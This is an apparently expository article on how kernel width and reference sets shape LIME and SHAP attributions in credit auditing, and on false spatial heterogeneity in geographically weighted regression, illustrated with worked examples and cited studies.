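| 40 | 1.5 | 0.21 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 60 | 0.8 | 0.29 |
| 80 | 4 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 9 | 0.005 |

Adding candidates from highest weight to lowest until their combined weight passes 0.95 gives a range of 40 to 80 neighbours. Reporting only the best candidate, 50, would hide that 60 fits nearly as well. The range reflects uncertainty about which bandwidth fits best, but it does not show whether a large bandwidth reflects a constant relationship or a noisy one.

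### LIME's default width

According to *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025), LIME's tabular software sets the neighbourhood width at 0.75√d, where d is the number of features. But *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, by Garreau and von Luxburg, gives the width as √(0.75d), and *S-LIME*, by Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), gives it as 0.75. With ten features, the three widths would be 2.37, 2.74 and 0.75, so an auditor should read the width from the code and report it.

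The default is very wide. In the standard version, the weight of a copy depends on k, the number of features that fall in a different bin from the case's own:

weight = exp(−k/(2ν²))

where ν is the width. If ν = 0.75√d, a copy that differs from the case in every feature still gets a weight of 0.41, however many features there are. A copy that matches the case in every bin gets 1. With four bins per feature, the average copy differs in three-quarters of its features and gets about 0.51. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* concludes that the default "cannot be regarded as truly local".

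As the width grows without limit, a feature's coefficient in Garreau and von Luxburg's formula approaches the average output of the copies in the case's own bin for that feature, minus the average output of all the other copies. In the limit, the case's other features do not affect the coefficient.

In *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations*, Bladen, Cutler and colleagues (2024) give an example in which LIME misses an interaction between two features. They trained a random forest on data where the outcome was 1 only if both features exceeded −1/3, so changing the first feature makes no difference when the second is below that threshold. LIME, with ten bins per feature and otherwise default settings, gave the first feature much the same importance whether the second was above or below the threshold. They conclude that LIME often needs tuning to detect such interactions, but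 that users rarely know the right answer to tune it towards.

Kernel SHAP has no width to choose, because Shapley's rule fixes its weights. Its users have to choose a reference set instead.

### A slope that changes sign

A model with one feature shows how much the width can matter even when the calculation contains no error at all. Let f(x) = x³ − 3x and let the case be x = 0. The auditor draws copies from a normal distribution centred on the case with standard deviation s, weights them equally and fits a line to the model's outputs. With enough copies, its slope is the covariance of x and f(x) divided by the variance of x:

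slope = (E[x⁴] − 3E[x²])/s² = (3s⁴ − 3s²)/s² = 3s² − 3

The slope is negative if s is below 1 and positive if s is above 1.

| Standard deviation s | Fitted slope | R squared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.97 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | −2.25 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 3.75 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.46 |

Both signs are correct, because a small increase in x lowers the output and an increase of more than √3 (about 1.73) raises it. The line averages over both effects, and s determines how many of the copies are far enough away to reverse the sign of its slope.

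LIME usually draws its copies from a broad distribution and then weights them, but the effect is similar if it doesn't bin the features. If the copies have a standard deviation of 2 and the kernel is Gaussian with width ν, the weighted copies behave like a sample with variance 4ν²/(4 + ν²). The sign changes when this variance equals 1, at a width of about 1.15.

### Attempts to find the right width

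Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, found that the choice of neighbourhood width can reduce an important feature's coefficient to zero. They studied a simplified version of LIME on the linear model f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight further features that the model ignored. At a width of 1, the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ were about 11.4 and −4.1, even though the model's two slopes were equally steep. At a width of 0.53, the coefficient of x₂ was zero.

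The cause is LIME's use of bins. The coefficient of x₂ compares copies inside the case's bin with copies outside it. As the width increases, the weighted average of x₂ moves from the case's own value towards the average of the data. At a width of 0.53, this average passes the middle of the bin. Copies inside and outside the bin then have the same average x₂, so x₂ contributes nothing to the difference between their average outputs in a linear model. Garreau and von Luxburg note that somebody could cause this deliberately or by accident, but they offer no principled way to choose the width.

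*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* examines the default version of Tabular LIME, in which the kernel width has no effect on the coefficients when the model being explained is linear. But with a nonlinear model trained on wine data, at least one coefficient changed sign as the width varied. The paper also states that every coefficient approaches zero as the width does, and its plots for the wine model show this.

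Their theory doesn't support that last claim as a general rule. With a single feature and no penalty, the coefficient is the average output inside the bin minus the average output outside it, whatever the width. A more likely cause is the small ridge penalty in LIME's software, which dominates the fit once nearly all the copies have weights close to zero. Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) demonstrate this effect in *OptiLIME* and recommend removing the penalty. They argue that it is meant for noisy data, and LIME's data contain no noise.

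Garreau and von Luxburg recommend large widths, partly to avoid vanishing coefficients, and consider the default width satisfactory. But a large width removes most of the locality that distinguishes LIME from a global method.

In experiments by Visani and colleagues, a wider kernel made repeated runs of LIME agree more closely but made the surrogate fit the model less well. As a compromise, their method, OptiLIME, lets the user set a target for R squared and looks for the largest width that meets it. They tried a target of 0.9 on a model that predicted people's risk of death from 79 clinical measurements. One more year of age added 3.56 to the predicted risk of a 65-year-old but only 0.79 to that of a 49-year-old, and the two explanations used different widths.

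The method assumes that R squared falls steadily as the kernel widens, but for the cubic model it does not. With a target of 0.9, the smallest errors give a width of 0.54 and a slope of −2.13, which is a reasonable description of the model near zero. With a target of 0.4, two widths give an R squared of exactly 0.4. The slope is −1.2 at a width of 0.77 and +6 at a width of 1.73.

An auditor can also make repeated runs agree more closely by drawing more copies, or by drawing them closer to the case. Gaudel and colleagues drew them closer, after finding that LIME gave every feature of a wine sample a coefficient of zero at a width of 0.1 because almost all the weight fell on the case itself. Raising the width from 0.75 to 100 changed the ranking of the features. Their method, S-LIME, draws equally weighted copies from a distribution whose spread is the chosen width, as in the cubic example.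 If the model is smooth, S-LIME's coefficients approach the model's gradient rather than zero as the width shrinks.

In tests on criminal justice data, S-LIME raised the average R squared for a small neural network from 0.31 to 0.79. It did not help with decision trees, whose output is flat almost everywhere and so has zero gradient there. Gaudel and colleagues also found that the best width can depend on the case. For three inputs to one deep network, R squared peaked at widths of 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02, a 200-fold range. For a logistic regression, the best width was the same in every case.

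In *BayLIME*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020) tried to make explanations depend less on the width. Their estimate is a weighted average of LIME's coefficients and a prior estimate, which can come from another attribution method or from explanations of similar cases. They drew 5,000 pairs of widths and measured how much the explanation changed relative to the change in width. Informative priors clearly reduced this sensitivity, while uninformative ones left it about the same as LIME's.

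This happens because the prior doesn't depend on the width, so averaging it in shrinks the part of the explanation that does. In the cubic example, a prior of zero with half the weight would halve every slope, but the sign would still change at s = 1. A prior of +2 with half the weight would move the sign change to s = 0.58. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a bad prior could make an explanation "consistently and robustly bad".

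### What recent work recommends

Research from 2025 and 2026 has not settled on a rule for choosing the neighbourhood's width. *Green LIME* (2025) recommends a small width when the model's output is highly nonlinear, but adds that choosing a sensible width is difficult or even impossible if nobody knows the shape of the output. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) lists the width among several sensitive settings that users have to tune.

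*Regional Explanations* (2026) applied LIME to a German credit data set with 1,000 applicants and 20 features, and found that a slight change in kernel width could change the coefficients considerably. It calls the choice of width indefinite when the true local importance of the features is unknown.

Some researchers select the width automatically. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME's many variants, describes OptiLIME and another method that adapts the kernel while training the surrogate. Others try to improve the surrogate, as *Beyond Linear Surrogates* does with HF-LIME, which had an average error 64.8% lower than LIME's across several data sets, models and widths. On diabetes data with a width of 0.1, the error for a random forest fell from 0.072 to 0.009. A better fit at every width is useful, but an auditor still has to decide which width suits the regulator's question.

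Fixed kernel widths are still in use. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses a width of 0.1 "to preserve locality", with 200 copies per case and a ridge surrogate. Whether such a setting works depends on the spread of the copies. If five independent features each had a standard deviation of 1, the chance that any of the 200 copies landed within three kernel widths of the case would be about 2.5%, so the ridge penalty would determine most of the result.

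### Why GWR's criteria do not transfer

Cross-validation and AICc stop GWR's window from shrinking because real outcomes contain noise, which a narrow window would fit. LIME's surrogate is also a local regression, but a deterministic model's outputs contain no noise, so these criteria would not stop LIME's width from shrinking in the same way.

In the cubic example, the variance of the surrogate's errors is 6s⁶, so halving the width divides it by 64. An auditor who selects the width for predictive accuracy will therefore keep narrowing it until there are too few copies to narrow it further. Fotheringham and colleagues observed the beginning of this pattern in GWR, where less noise led to smaller bandwidths. For LIME, the selected width would mostly reflect how many copies the auditor could generate.

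Predicting the case itself gives even less guidance. Suppose the auditor leaves out x = 0 and uses the surrogate to predict the model's output there. The prediction is correctly 0 at every width, even though the surrogate's slope ranges from nearly −3 to 9 or more. At x = 1, the prediction is too high by 3s², so the narrowest width again gives the smallest error. As the width approaches zero, the surrogate's slope approaches the gradient, which an auditor could compute without LIME and which is of little use for decision trees.

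The auditor also has a different goal from the geographer, who may want to predict the price of an unsold house. If a bandwidth predicts such prices well, there is some reason to trust it. An auditor does not need to predict the model's output for another applicant, because they can run the model.

The criteria apply if the auditor fits a local regression to noisy outcomes, such as whether borrowers repaid, but that regression would describe the borrowers, not the lender's model. A trade-off like the one caused by noise also arises when the auditor can query the model on only a few copies. The best width then depends on how many copies the auditor can query, not on any scale in the model.

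R squared, calculated on fresh copies, is still a useful check on how well a line describes the model at a given width. An auditor cannot use it to choose the width, because the right width depends on the size of the changes they want to know about, and the no-free-lunch theorem rules out a single explanation that suits every purpose.

### Reporting a range of widths

The auditor can report the attribution over a range of widths and say where in that range its sign stays the same. For the cubic model, the auditor would report that the slope is negative for every width s below 1, with an R squared of 0.93 at s = 0.5, and positive for every s above 1.

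The auditor should choose the range of widths to suit the question. If an applicant could realistically change their debt-to-income ratio by 1 to 5 percentage points before reapplying, the auditor can use copies whose standard deviation runs from 1 to 5 points. The auditor should fix this range before seeing any results, since a lender could otherwise pick a width that removes an awkward feature from the explanation or reverses its sign. As in S-LIME, the auditor should sample the copies around the case and fit the surrogate without a penalty. The number of copies should increase until repeated runs give consistent results.

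Relying on a single narrow width is unsafe because it can miss a threshold in the model. Suppose the risk score jumps by 0.20 once the debt ratio rises 2 points above the applicant's current level. The fitted slope per point is 0.00005 when s is 0.5, 0.024 when s is 2 and 0.010 when s is 8. The slope is positive at every width and largest when s equals the distance to the threshold. An auditor who used only the narrowest width might report that debt had no effect on the score.

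When a model has several features, the report has to give the spread of each one. For the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁(x₂² − 1) with the case at zero, the slope for x₁ is s₂² − 1, where s₂ is the standard deviation of x₂ among the copies. The slope is −1 if x₂ stays fixed and +3 if x₂ has a standard deviation of 2. The spread of x₁ makes no difference. Using a separate width for each feature, the idea behind MGWR, can therefore show which feature's range causes a slope to change sign, but only if the auditor also varies the widths of features other than the one whose slope is measured.

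Even when the slope keeps the same sign over the whole range, it is still an average. In the cubic model, the slope at s = 0.9 is −0.57, but about 5% of the copies lie more than 1.73 from the case, where the model's output moves in the opposite direction. When the question concerns one feature, the auditor can avoid this problem by plotting the model's output over the relevant range while holding the other features fixed. If the applicant has a particular change in mind, such as paying off a loan, the auditor can answer the question by running the model with that change, without choosing a width.

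## False heterogeneity in spatial regression

Even with a bandwidth that predicts well, GWR can produce false heterogeneity, which is a map of varying slopes when the true relationship is the same everywhere. Collinearity can cause it, as in Wheeler and Tiefelsdorf's simulations for Georgia, where every true slope was 1. Even when the inputs are uncorrelated, it can arise from a curved relationship that GWR approximates with straight lines, from errors that are similar in neighbouring places, or from missing variables tied to place.

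### Curved relationships

Suppose an input x rises steadily from 0 at the western end of a 10 km road to 10 at the eastern end, and the outcome is y = x². The relationship is the same everywhere, but GWR with a bisquare kernel and a 2 km bandwidth gives different coefficients from place to place.

| Distance from the western end | Local slope | Local constant |
|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 4 | −3.4 |
| 5 km | 10 | −24.4 |
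| 8 km | 16 | −63.4 |

The curve gets steeper as x increases, and each window covers a different part of it. The slope appears to depend on location only because x has a spatial pattern. If the same values of x were scattered at random along the road, every window would contain nearly the full range and every local slope would be close to 10, the slope from an ordinary regression.

On this road, no statistical method could prove that curvature is the cause. Since x equals the distance in kilometres, the outcome also equals distance times x, as it would if the effect of x really grew from west to east. To separate the two explanations, the analyst needs distant places with the same x. If the road continued for another 10 km while x fell back to 0, curvature would give a slope of 6 at both 3 km and 17 km, but a real change in the effect from west to east would give different slopes.

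In *Are We Modelling Spatially Varying Processes or Non-linear Relationships?*, Sachdeva, Fotheringham and colleagues (2022) advise analysts to check whether a relationship is curved before they attribute its varying slopes to location. They describe a simple screening procedure for the results of any local model and demonstrate it on simulated data and a real data set. In a conference abstract with the same title, Sachdeva, Fotheringham and colleagues (2021) applied a diagnostic test to real estate and voting data and recommended it for all studies of local coefficients. The advice carries some weight because Fotheringham is one of GWR's inventors.

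Sachdeva and colleagues also show that the opposite mistake is possible. A generalised additive model (GAM) fits a smooth curve for each input instead of a straight line. If the true relationships are straight lines whose slopes vary by place, a GAM can make them look curved.

An analyst can look for curvature by plotting the local slopes against the input. In the road example, the points would lie on the line 2x, and adding x² to the ordinary regression would give a perfect fit with constant coefficients. Adding x² to GWR works much less well, because x and x² have a correlation of 0.996 inside the window at the middle of the road.

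### Errors that are correlated in space

Many of the factors that a regression leaves to its error term cluster geographically, so neighbouring places tend to have similar errors. Statisticians call such errors spatially autocorrelated.

Suppose a window contains ten three-bedroom houses on one street and ten four-bedroom houses on another. The local slope for bedrooms is the difference between the two average prices. If the errors are independent with a standard deviation of £50,000, the standard error of the slope is about £22,400. If errors on the same street have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because one street is louder, the standard error rises to about £52,400. Local slopes will then vary between windows much more than an analyst who assumes independent errors would expect, even if a bedroom is worth the same everywhere.

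The harm arises only if house sizes are clustered by street, as the errors are. If each street had five houses of each size, the streets' shared errors would cancel out and the standard error would be only £15,800.

Harris, Brunsdon and colleagues (2017) tested how often correlated errors make constant slopes appear to vary in GWR, in *Introducing bootstrap methods to investigate coefficient non-stationarity in spatial regression models*. They simulated data for Georgia's 159 counties from six processes, each with three inputs, two of which were either weakly or strongly correlated. Two processes had constant coefficients and independent errors, two had constant coefficients and correlated errors, and two had varying coefficients and independent errors. They generated 30 data sets from each process, 180 in total.

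They used two kinds of test. The permutation test shuffles the data among the counties, as in the Tyne and Wear study. The other is a parametric bootstrap, which works as follows:

1. Fit a null model, meaning a model with constant coefficients, to the data.
2. Use the fitted model to simulate 99 new sets of outcomes, keeping every county's inputs as they are.
3. Fit GWR to each set and record how much each local coefficient varies between counties.
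4. Count the simulated sets in which a coefficient varies at least as much as in the original data, and divide by 100 to get the p-value.

Harris and colleagues ran the bootstrap with four null models. The simplest was an ordinary regression with independent errors. In two others, the errors were correlated, either across the whole map or only between near neighbours. In the fourth, the lag model, each county's outcome depended directly on its neighbours' outcomes. The researchers measured variation by the standard deviation of the local coefficients. In a modified version, they first divided each coefficient by its standard error so that a few erratic estimates could not dominate the result.

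The table gives the typical verdicts, with the modified version for the bootstrap. Collinearity made little difference to them.

| True process | GWR bandwidth, share of the data | Permutation test | Bootstrap, independent errors | Bootstrap, correlated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant coefficients, independent errors | Close to 100% | Constant | Constant | Constant |
| Constant coefficients, correlated errors | 41.7% on average | Varying (wrong) | Varying (wrong) | Constant |
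| Varying coefficients, independent errors | 15.9% on average | Constant (wrong) | Varying | Varying, but often not for the local constant |

When the errors were correlated, GWR selected local bandwidths even though the true coefficients were constant, and the permutation test wrongly indicated that all four varied. The bootstrap's result on the same data depended on the null model. It was usually wrong with the lag model as the null, so including some spatial structure in the null model is not enough to solve the problem.

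Three coefficients from single data sets show how the null model determines the result of the bootstrap test. Variation is significant in this test when the observed figure exceeds 95% of the simulated figures.

| Slope | Observed variation | 95% point, independent errors | 95% point, correlated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly constant | 2.86 | 2.73 | 3.42 |
| Truly varying | 3.53 | 1.55 | 3.83 |
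| Truly varying | 10.69 | 2.45 | 7.32 |

If the null model assumes independent errors, the analyst wrongly concludes that the first slope varies. If it assumes correlated errors, the analyst avoids that mistake but misses real variation in the second slope. Only the third slope varies enough for both tests to detect it.

Model fit was also a poor guide. In the data set with the truly constant slope, GWR had the lowest AICc, at 522.0, compared with 523.4 for the regression with correlated errors and 545.5 for ordinary regression. But GWR's coefficients were about six times as far from the truth as those of the regression with correlated errors.

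The experiment is a limited test of how well the bootstrap detects real variation. In the data sets with varying coefficients, the errors accounted for only about 0.1% of the variation in the outcome, and few real data sets have so little noise. Harris and colleagues also used only basic GWR and a small sample.

### Why autocorrelation and heterogeneity overlap

A better test can't fully separate correlated errors from varying slopes, because a varying slope produces correlated errors in any model that assumes a constant one. Suppose the slope at place i is b + dᵢ, where b is the average slope and dᵢ is the local departure from it. The outcome is then

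yᵢ = a + (b + dᵢ)xᵢ + eᵢ = a + b·xᵢ + (dᵢxᵢ + eᵢ)

The right-hand version has a constant slope, and the term in brackets is its error. If both the departures and the input cluster on the map, this error usually does too. Conversely, if the true errors are correlated, GWR can absorb them into its local constant and slopes. With one observation per place, the data alone can't determine how much of the bracketed total is dᵢxᵢ and how much is eᵢ.

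In *A Simulation Study on Specifying a Regression Model for Spatial Data*, Harris (2019) measured the consequences by comparing ordinary regression, a regression with correlated errors, and GWR on 400 further data sets for the Georgia counties. On average, GWR had the best AICc when the slopes were constant and the errors correlated, while the regression with constant slopes and correlated errors had the best AICc when the slopes varied strongly. Selecting the model with the best AICc would therefore have tended to lead an analyst to the wrong explanation in both situations.

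The tests again made errors in both directions. The permutation test detected strongly varying slopes but tended to miss weakly varying ones. The bootstrap with a correlated-error null did the reverse. Harris attributes part of this to GWR itself, which exaggerated weak variation and smoothed away strong variation. He concludes that analysts should not expect to remove the identification problem entirely, and need to know their data's properties and the question they want to answer.

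### Missing variables tied to place

Correlated errors that are unrelated to the inputs make local slopes erratic but do not bias them. A missing variable can bias them if it affects the outcome and varies with an input.

Suppose an extra bedroom adds £20,000 to a house's price everywhere, and the model leaves out school quality. In the western suburbs, larger houses are closer to good schools, so each extra bedroom is associated with another £15,000 of value from the schools. In the east, house size and school quality are unrelated. GWR will give a slope of about £35,000 per bedroom in the west and £20,000 in the east. Data from more sales would make both estimates more precise, but the western one would still be about £15,000 too high.

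Heterogeneity that appears when a variable is missing can be real or false. In Tyne and Wear, if access to the light railway changes how class affects car ownership, as Brunsdon and colleagues suggested, the slope for class really does vary. If access only changes the number of cars and is correlated with class in part of the county, the same kind of map can arise from a constant slope.

Place can matter in three ways, according to *Spatial Context as a Time-Invariant Confounder* (Li and Fotheringham, 2026) and a tutorial on that paper, *MGWFER*. It can shift the outcome directly, change the slopes, or influence the inputs, as when wealthy regions invest more in public transport. MGWR allows for the first two. If place influences both the inputs and the outcome, a local slope contains the input's own effect plus part of the effect of place.

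Their remedy requires several observations of each place over time. Let cᵢ be the combined effect of everything about place i that stays the same:

yᵢₜ = cᵢ + bᵢxᵢₜ + eᵢₜ

Subtracting each place's average over time gives

yᵢₜ − ȳᵢ = bᵢ(xᵢₜ − x̄ᵢ) + (eᵢₜ − ēᵢ)

The term cᵢ disappears, whether or not anyone measured what it represents. Economists call this the fixed-effects method. Li and Fotheringham apply MGWR to the transformed data and then use the estimated slopes to recover each place's fixed effect.

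The tutorial reruns the original simulation on a smaller grid of 225 places and three periods. A missing variable has a correlation of about 0.84 with each of four inputs. The slopes for the first two inputs vary, the slope for the third is 1.5 everywhere, and the slope for the fourth is zero everywhere.

| | MGWR on the pooled data | MGWR with fixed effects |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the first slope | 2.30 | 0.18 |
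| Correlation of the first slope's map with the truth | −0.46 | 0.82 |
| Typical error in the fourth slope | 1.86 | 0.14 |

Without fixed effects, the estimated map of the first slope looked more like a mirror image of the true map than like the true map. Fixed effects removed most of the bias but not all of the false heterogeneity. The selected bandwidths for the two constant slopes were 116 and 62 neighbours, although a constant effect should have a bandwidth near the maximum. The fourth slope appeared significant in 23 of the 225 places.

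The simulation suits the method because the missing variable never changes over time. Millimet and Bellemare (2025), in *On the (Mis) Use of the Fixed Effects Estimator*, show that fixed-effects estimates can be considerably biased when researchers add more periods and supposedly permanent attributes change. *A Latent Factor Panel Approach to Spatiotemporal Causal Inference* (2025) also warns that unmeasured causes may vary over both time and space. The method has another limitation in the school example, where most houses keep the same number of bedrooms from one sale to the next, so subtracting averages would leave almost no data from which to value a bedroom.

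The problem is worse with only a single map. In *The Spatial Confounding Endgame*, Huang (2026) proves a result for data on a regular grid with a missing variable whose influence fades at very fine scales. If the spatial pattern of the remaining variation is unknown, every value of an input's effect, positive or negative, is compatible with the data, however large the map. This result is for a single constant effect, and estimating a separate effect for every place requires even more from the data. The signs of published slopes therefore depend on information from outside the map, such as changes over time, or on stronger assumptions about the missing variable, though the theorem does not show that most of these signs are wrong.

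### What constant effects would look like

A test of heterogeneity is reliable only to the extent that it correctly represents what the data would look like if effects were constant. The permutation test compares the real map with shuffled data, in which neither the inputs nor the errors have a spatial pattern. A low p-value is therefore evidence against constant slopes and patternless data together, and cannot show which assumption is wrong. The p-value of 0.04 for social class in Tyne and Wear came from a test of this kind, so correlated errors could explain it as well as a varying slope could.

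The bootstrap has two advantages over shuffling. It leaves the inputs in place, so the simulated data have the same clusters and local correlations as the real data. It also lets the analyst choose the null model. Harris and colleagues describe their test as general, so an analyst who suspects curvature can simulate outcomes from a model in which each input has the same curve at every location. They still recommend a separate check for collinearity, because the bootstrap can't distinguish variation caused by collinearity from real variation.

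A null model can also lead an analyst to the right conclusion for the wrong reason. A straight line fitted to the outcomes on the x² road is too low by 16.7 at both ends and too high by 8.3 in the middle. These errors cluster on the map, so an analyst using a null model with correlated errors might well conclude, correctly, that the relationship does not vary by place, but would still be describing a curve with a straight line.

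Analysts do better to report the result under several null models than to always use the strictest one, since a model with sufficiently flexible errors can absorb real variation. If the variation is significant under all of them, none of those models explains it. If it is significant only when the null model assumes independent errors, the data are not enough to tell whether the slope varies, and it would be wrong either to call the slope constant or to publish its map as a discovery.

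### Evidence of real variation

GWR's defenders reply that careful use can still detect real variation, and that geographers have good reason to look for it. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, Fotheringham and Li (2023) describe a long-standing split in geography over whether place significantly affects behaviour. They argue that models can help bridge this split by including both the direct effects of place on an outcome and its effects on the regression slopes.

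Simulations, including those of Páez and colleagues, support part of this reply. Kang and Oshan found that MGWR can recognise a constant slope among varying ones. On their grid of 625 places, with inputs that were neither clustered nor correlated, the median bandwidth was 623 neighbours for the constant slope, 147 for the intercept and 50 for the other slope. The last two coefficients did vary in the simulated data. The constant slope's median bandwidth stayed at 623 when the outcome was noisier. Basic GWR had to use a single bandwidth, with a median of 90, for all three coefficients. But these simulations used independent errors, so they do not show whether MGWR would recognise a constant slope if the errors were correlated.

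Harris works through an example using real data on the share of adults in each Georgia county who had a bachelor's degree. GWR, with a bandwidth of 141 of the 159 counties, fitted better than either constant-coefficient model. He used 999 simulations to test each of the six inputs against two null models. Three slopes varied significantly when tested against the null model with independent errors.

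| Input | p-value, independent errors | p-value, correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Share of residents born abroad | below 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Share of African American residents | 0.003 | 0.057 |
| Total population | 0.041 | 0.133 |

Only the slope for residents born abroad varied significantly under both. Harris then fitted a version of GWR with a separate bandwidth for each input. It selected bandwidths of 54 counties for the share born abroad and 146 for the share of African American residents, while the other coefficients, including the local constant, did not vary across the state. Its AICc was 20.8 lower than basic GWR's.

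This is much better evidence than a striking map or a permutation test, because the variation is larger than correlated errors of the kind Harris modelled would usually produce. The slope was larger in the north of the state, which Harris suggests might reflect the international population around several universities there. If so, adding a variable that distinguished academics and students from other residents born abroad might make the slope nearly constant. Curvature could also explain the variation, because Harris transformed the population variable to allow for it but entered the share born abroad as a linear term.

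## When a model's attributions differ between cases

Curvature could explain the varying slope that Harris found in Georgia. An auditor can test a model for curvature directly by changing an applicant's income and rerunning the model. This can reveal why two applicants have different attributions, which the attributions alone do not show.

### One rule and two groups

Suppose a credit model scores everybody by the logarithm of income, adding 50 points each time income doubles. The slope is about 72/income points per pound, so an extra £1,000 adds about 3.6 points at an income of £20,000 and 0.9 points, a quarter as much, at £80,000.

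In group A, 80% of applicants earn £20,000 and 20% earn £80,000. In group B, which is the same size, the shares are reversed. The average slope is 3.07 points per £1,000 in group A and 1.44 in group B. The model applies one formula to everybody and doesn't use group membership. As on the x² road, the average slopes differ because the two groups are concentrated on different parts of the same curve. An auditor who compares these averages might wrongly report that the model gives income twice as much weight in group A, and call this unequal treatment.

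Whether the slopes differ even depends on the units. A 1% rise in income adds 0.72 points to every applicant's score, so an auditor who measured income changes in percentages would find no difference.

The auditor's report conflates three claims: that the slopes differ, that the rule differs by group, and that the outcomes differ. A second model, which uses the same logarithm but deducts 60 points from everyone in group B, shows that one of these claims can be true when another is false.

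| Model | Average slopes differ | Rule differs by group | Average scores differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of income | Yes | No | Yes, by 60 points |
| The same, minus 60 points for group B | Yes | Yes | No |

Claims about slopes, rules and outcomes need different tests. To measure a slope, the auditor raises an applicant's income slightly and reruns the model. To find out whether the rule differs between groups, the auditor changes the applicant's group and keeps everything else the same. If the model does not take group as an input, two applicants with identical inputs get the same score, but a proxy such as postcode can still make the effect of income differ between groups. The auditor can check this by raising income by the same amount in two postcodes and comparing the effects. To compare outcomes, the auditor needs only the groups' average scores or approval rates, not attributions.

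Applying a single rule to everyone is not a complete defence either. Scoring by the logarithm of income still puts group B 60 points ahead on average, which could matter under a state law on disparate impact.

### How the reference set creates and hides differences

SHAP values also depend on the choice of reference set. The table gives the SHAP values for income in the first model, measured from the average of all applicants and from the average of the applicant's own group.

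| Applicant | Reference set: everyone | Reference set: own group |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, £20,000 | −50 | −20 |
| Group A, £80,000 | +50 | +80 |
| Group B, £20,000 | −50 | −80 |
| Group B, £80,000 | +50 | +20 |
| Average, group A | −30 | 0 |
| Average, group B | +30 | 0 |

When the reference set includes everyone, applicants with the same income get the same SHAP value, and the gap between the groups' average SHAP values equals the 60-point gap in scores. When each group has its own reference set, the gap between the averages disappears, but two people who both earn £80,000 get values of +80 and +20, although the model treats them identically.

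The disappearance follows from how SHAP values are calculated. An applicant's values add up to their score minus the reference set's average score, so when the reference set is the applicant's own group, the totals must average zero in that group. This would happen even if the lender scored the two groups by completely different rules, so it isn't evidence of fairness. Separate reference sets are useful for explaining why somebody scored below their group's average, but not for comparing groups.

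### Local reference sets for local models

The case for a local reference set is stronger when the model is local. In *Local Spatial TreeSHAP*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied perceived resilience in 779 communities in two Beijing districts after the rainstorm of July 2023. Their model fits a separate random forest for each community, using the 50 nearest communities and a bisquare kernel. Its R squared on held-out communities was 0.741, compared with 0.301 for a single forest.

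TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for decision trees, handles a missing feature by following both branches of each split on that feature and weighting each branch by how many training cases went down it. The usual version counts every case equally, even if nearby cases had more weight in the forest. Zhao and colleagues use the forest's geographic weights instead.

Suppose a tree has one split and predicts 20 on the left and 30 on the right. If 60% of the cases go left, the usual base value is 24. If those cases are mostly far from the community being explained and carry only 30% of the geographic weight, the local base value is 27. If the tree predicts 30 for that community, its attributions total +3 instead of +6. Zhao and colleagues prove that the local base value plus the attributions still equals the prediction.

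In Beijing, the change removed a pattern in which communities with high predicted resilience had uniformly high attributions only because they were far above the overall average. Local attributions were also very scattered, and Zhao and colleagues found clear patterns only after grouping the communities by level of urbanisation. They support this comparison with plots and descriptions but give no numerical measure of how much the attributions changed.

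Zhao and colleagues report that Moran's I, which measures how closely neighbouring values resemble each other, was on average 66.2% lower for the local attributions than for the raw inputs. For the share of land under hard surfaces such as roads and roofs, it was 0.54 for the raw input and 0.09 for the attributions. They conclude that the mechanisms of resilience vary more from place to place than the physical conditions do.

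This doesn't follow, because a local reference set can produce the same fall when the effect is constant. Suppose an input rises by 1 per kilometre along a 10 km road, and each unit adds 2 points to the model's prediction everywhere. The input's SHAP value, measured from the overall average, climbs steadily from −10 to +10 and has the same Moran's I as the input. If the SHAP value is instead measured from the average of a symmetrical local window, it is zero except near the ends of the road.

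A local reference set also moves part of the difference between two places' predictions into their base values. Two of the communities that Zhao and colleagues examined closely had predicted scores of 18.33 and 17.42, a difference of 0.91. Their base values were 19.10 and 18.55, which account for 0.55 of that difference and leave only 0.36 to the attributions. A lender that compared each applicant with others in the same postcode would hide differences between postcodes in the same way, unless the audit also reported the base values.

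Zhao and colleagues checked their results by interviewing 12 officials and residents, who largely confirmed them. In the most urbanised of the three communities examined, the researchers explain a positive contribution from the river network by the buffering effect of managed waterways, and a negative effect at moderate river densities by the flood risk from two parallel rivers. Both explanations may be right, but plausible reasons are easy to find for either sign, so local knowledge could have supported whichever result the method produced.

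### Tests with known variation

Simulated data provide a stricter test because the researcher knows how the effects really vary. *GeoShapley* (Li, 2023) describes a 2022 study that applied SHAP to boosted trees trained on simulated spatial data. The resulting spatial effects were very similar to those from MGWR and the spatial lag model. However, SHAP could calculate the necessary interactions only for tree models, and it treated the two map coordinates as separate features. The GeoShapley method works with any model and treats location as a single feature.

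To test it, Li generated outcomes at 2,500 points on a square grid from the formula

y = f₀(place) + β₁(place)·x₁ + β₂(place)·x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄²

so that two slopes varied by place, one was constant, and one input had the same curved effect everywhere. Applied to the formula itself, GeoShapley recovered every part. Li then added noise, trained seven kinds of model on the data and explained each of them. No model could be expected to achieve an R squared above about 0.975.

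| Model | R squared | Effects shown by GeoShapley |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.757 | Constant slopes only |
| Random forest | 0.906 | Some of the true patterns, with noticeable noise |
| MGWR | 0.943 | The varying slopes, less accurately, but not the curve |
| Boosted trees | 0.964 | The varying slopes and the curve |
| Support vector machine | 0.969 | Nearly all effects correct |
| Gaussian process | 0.971 | Nearly all effects correct |
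| Neural network | 0.971 | Nearly all effects correct |

The R squared for MGWR comes from the data used to fit it, and the others come from held-out data. Since the explainer was the same throughout, the errors in the random forest's maps came mainly from the forest. The forest predicted well, but its attributions varied where the true effects were constant.

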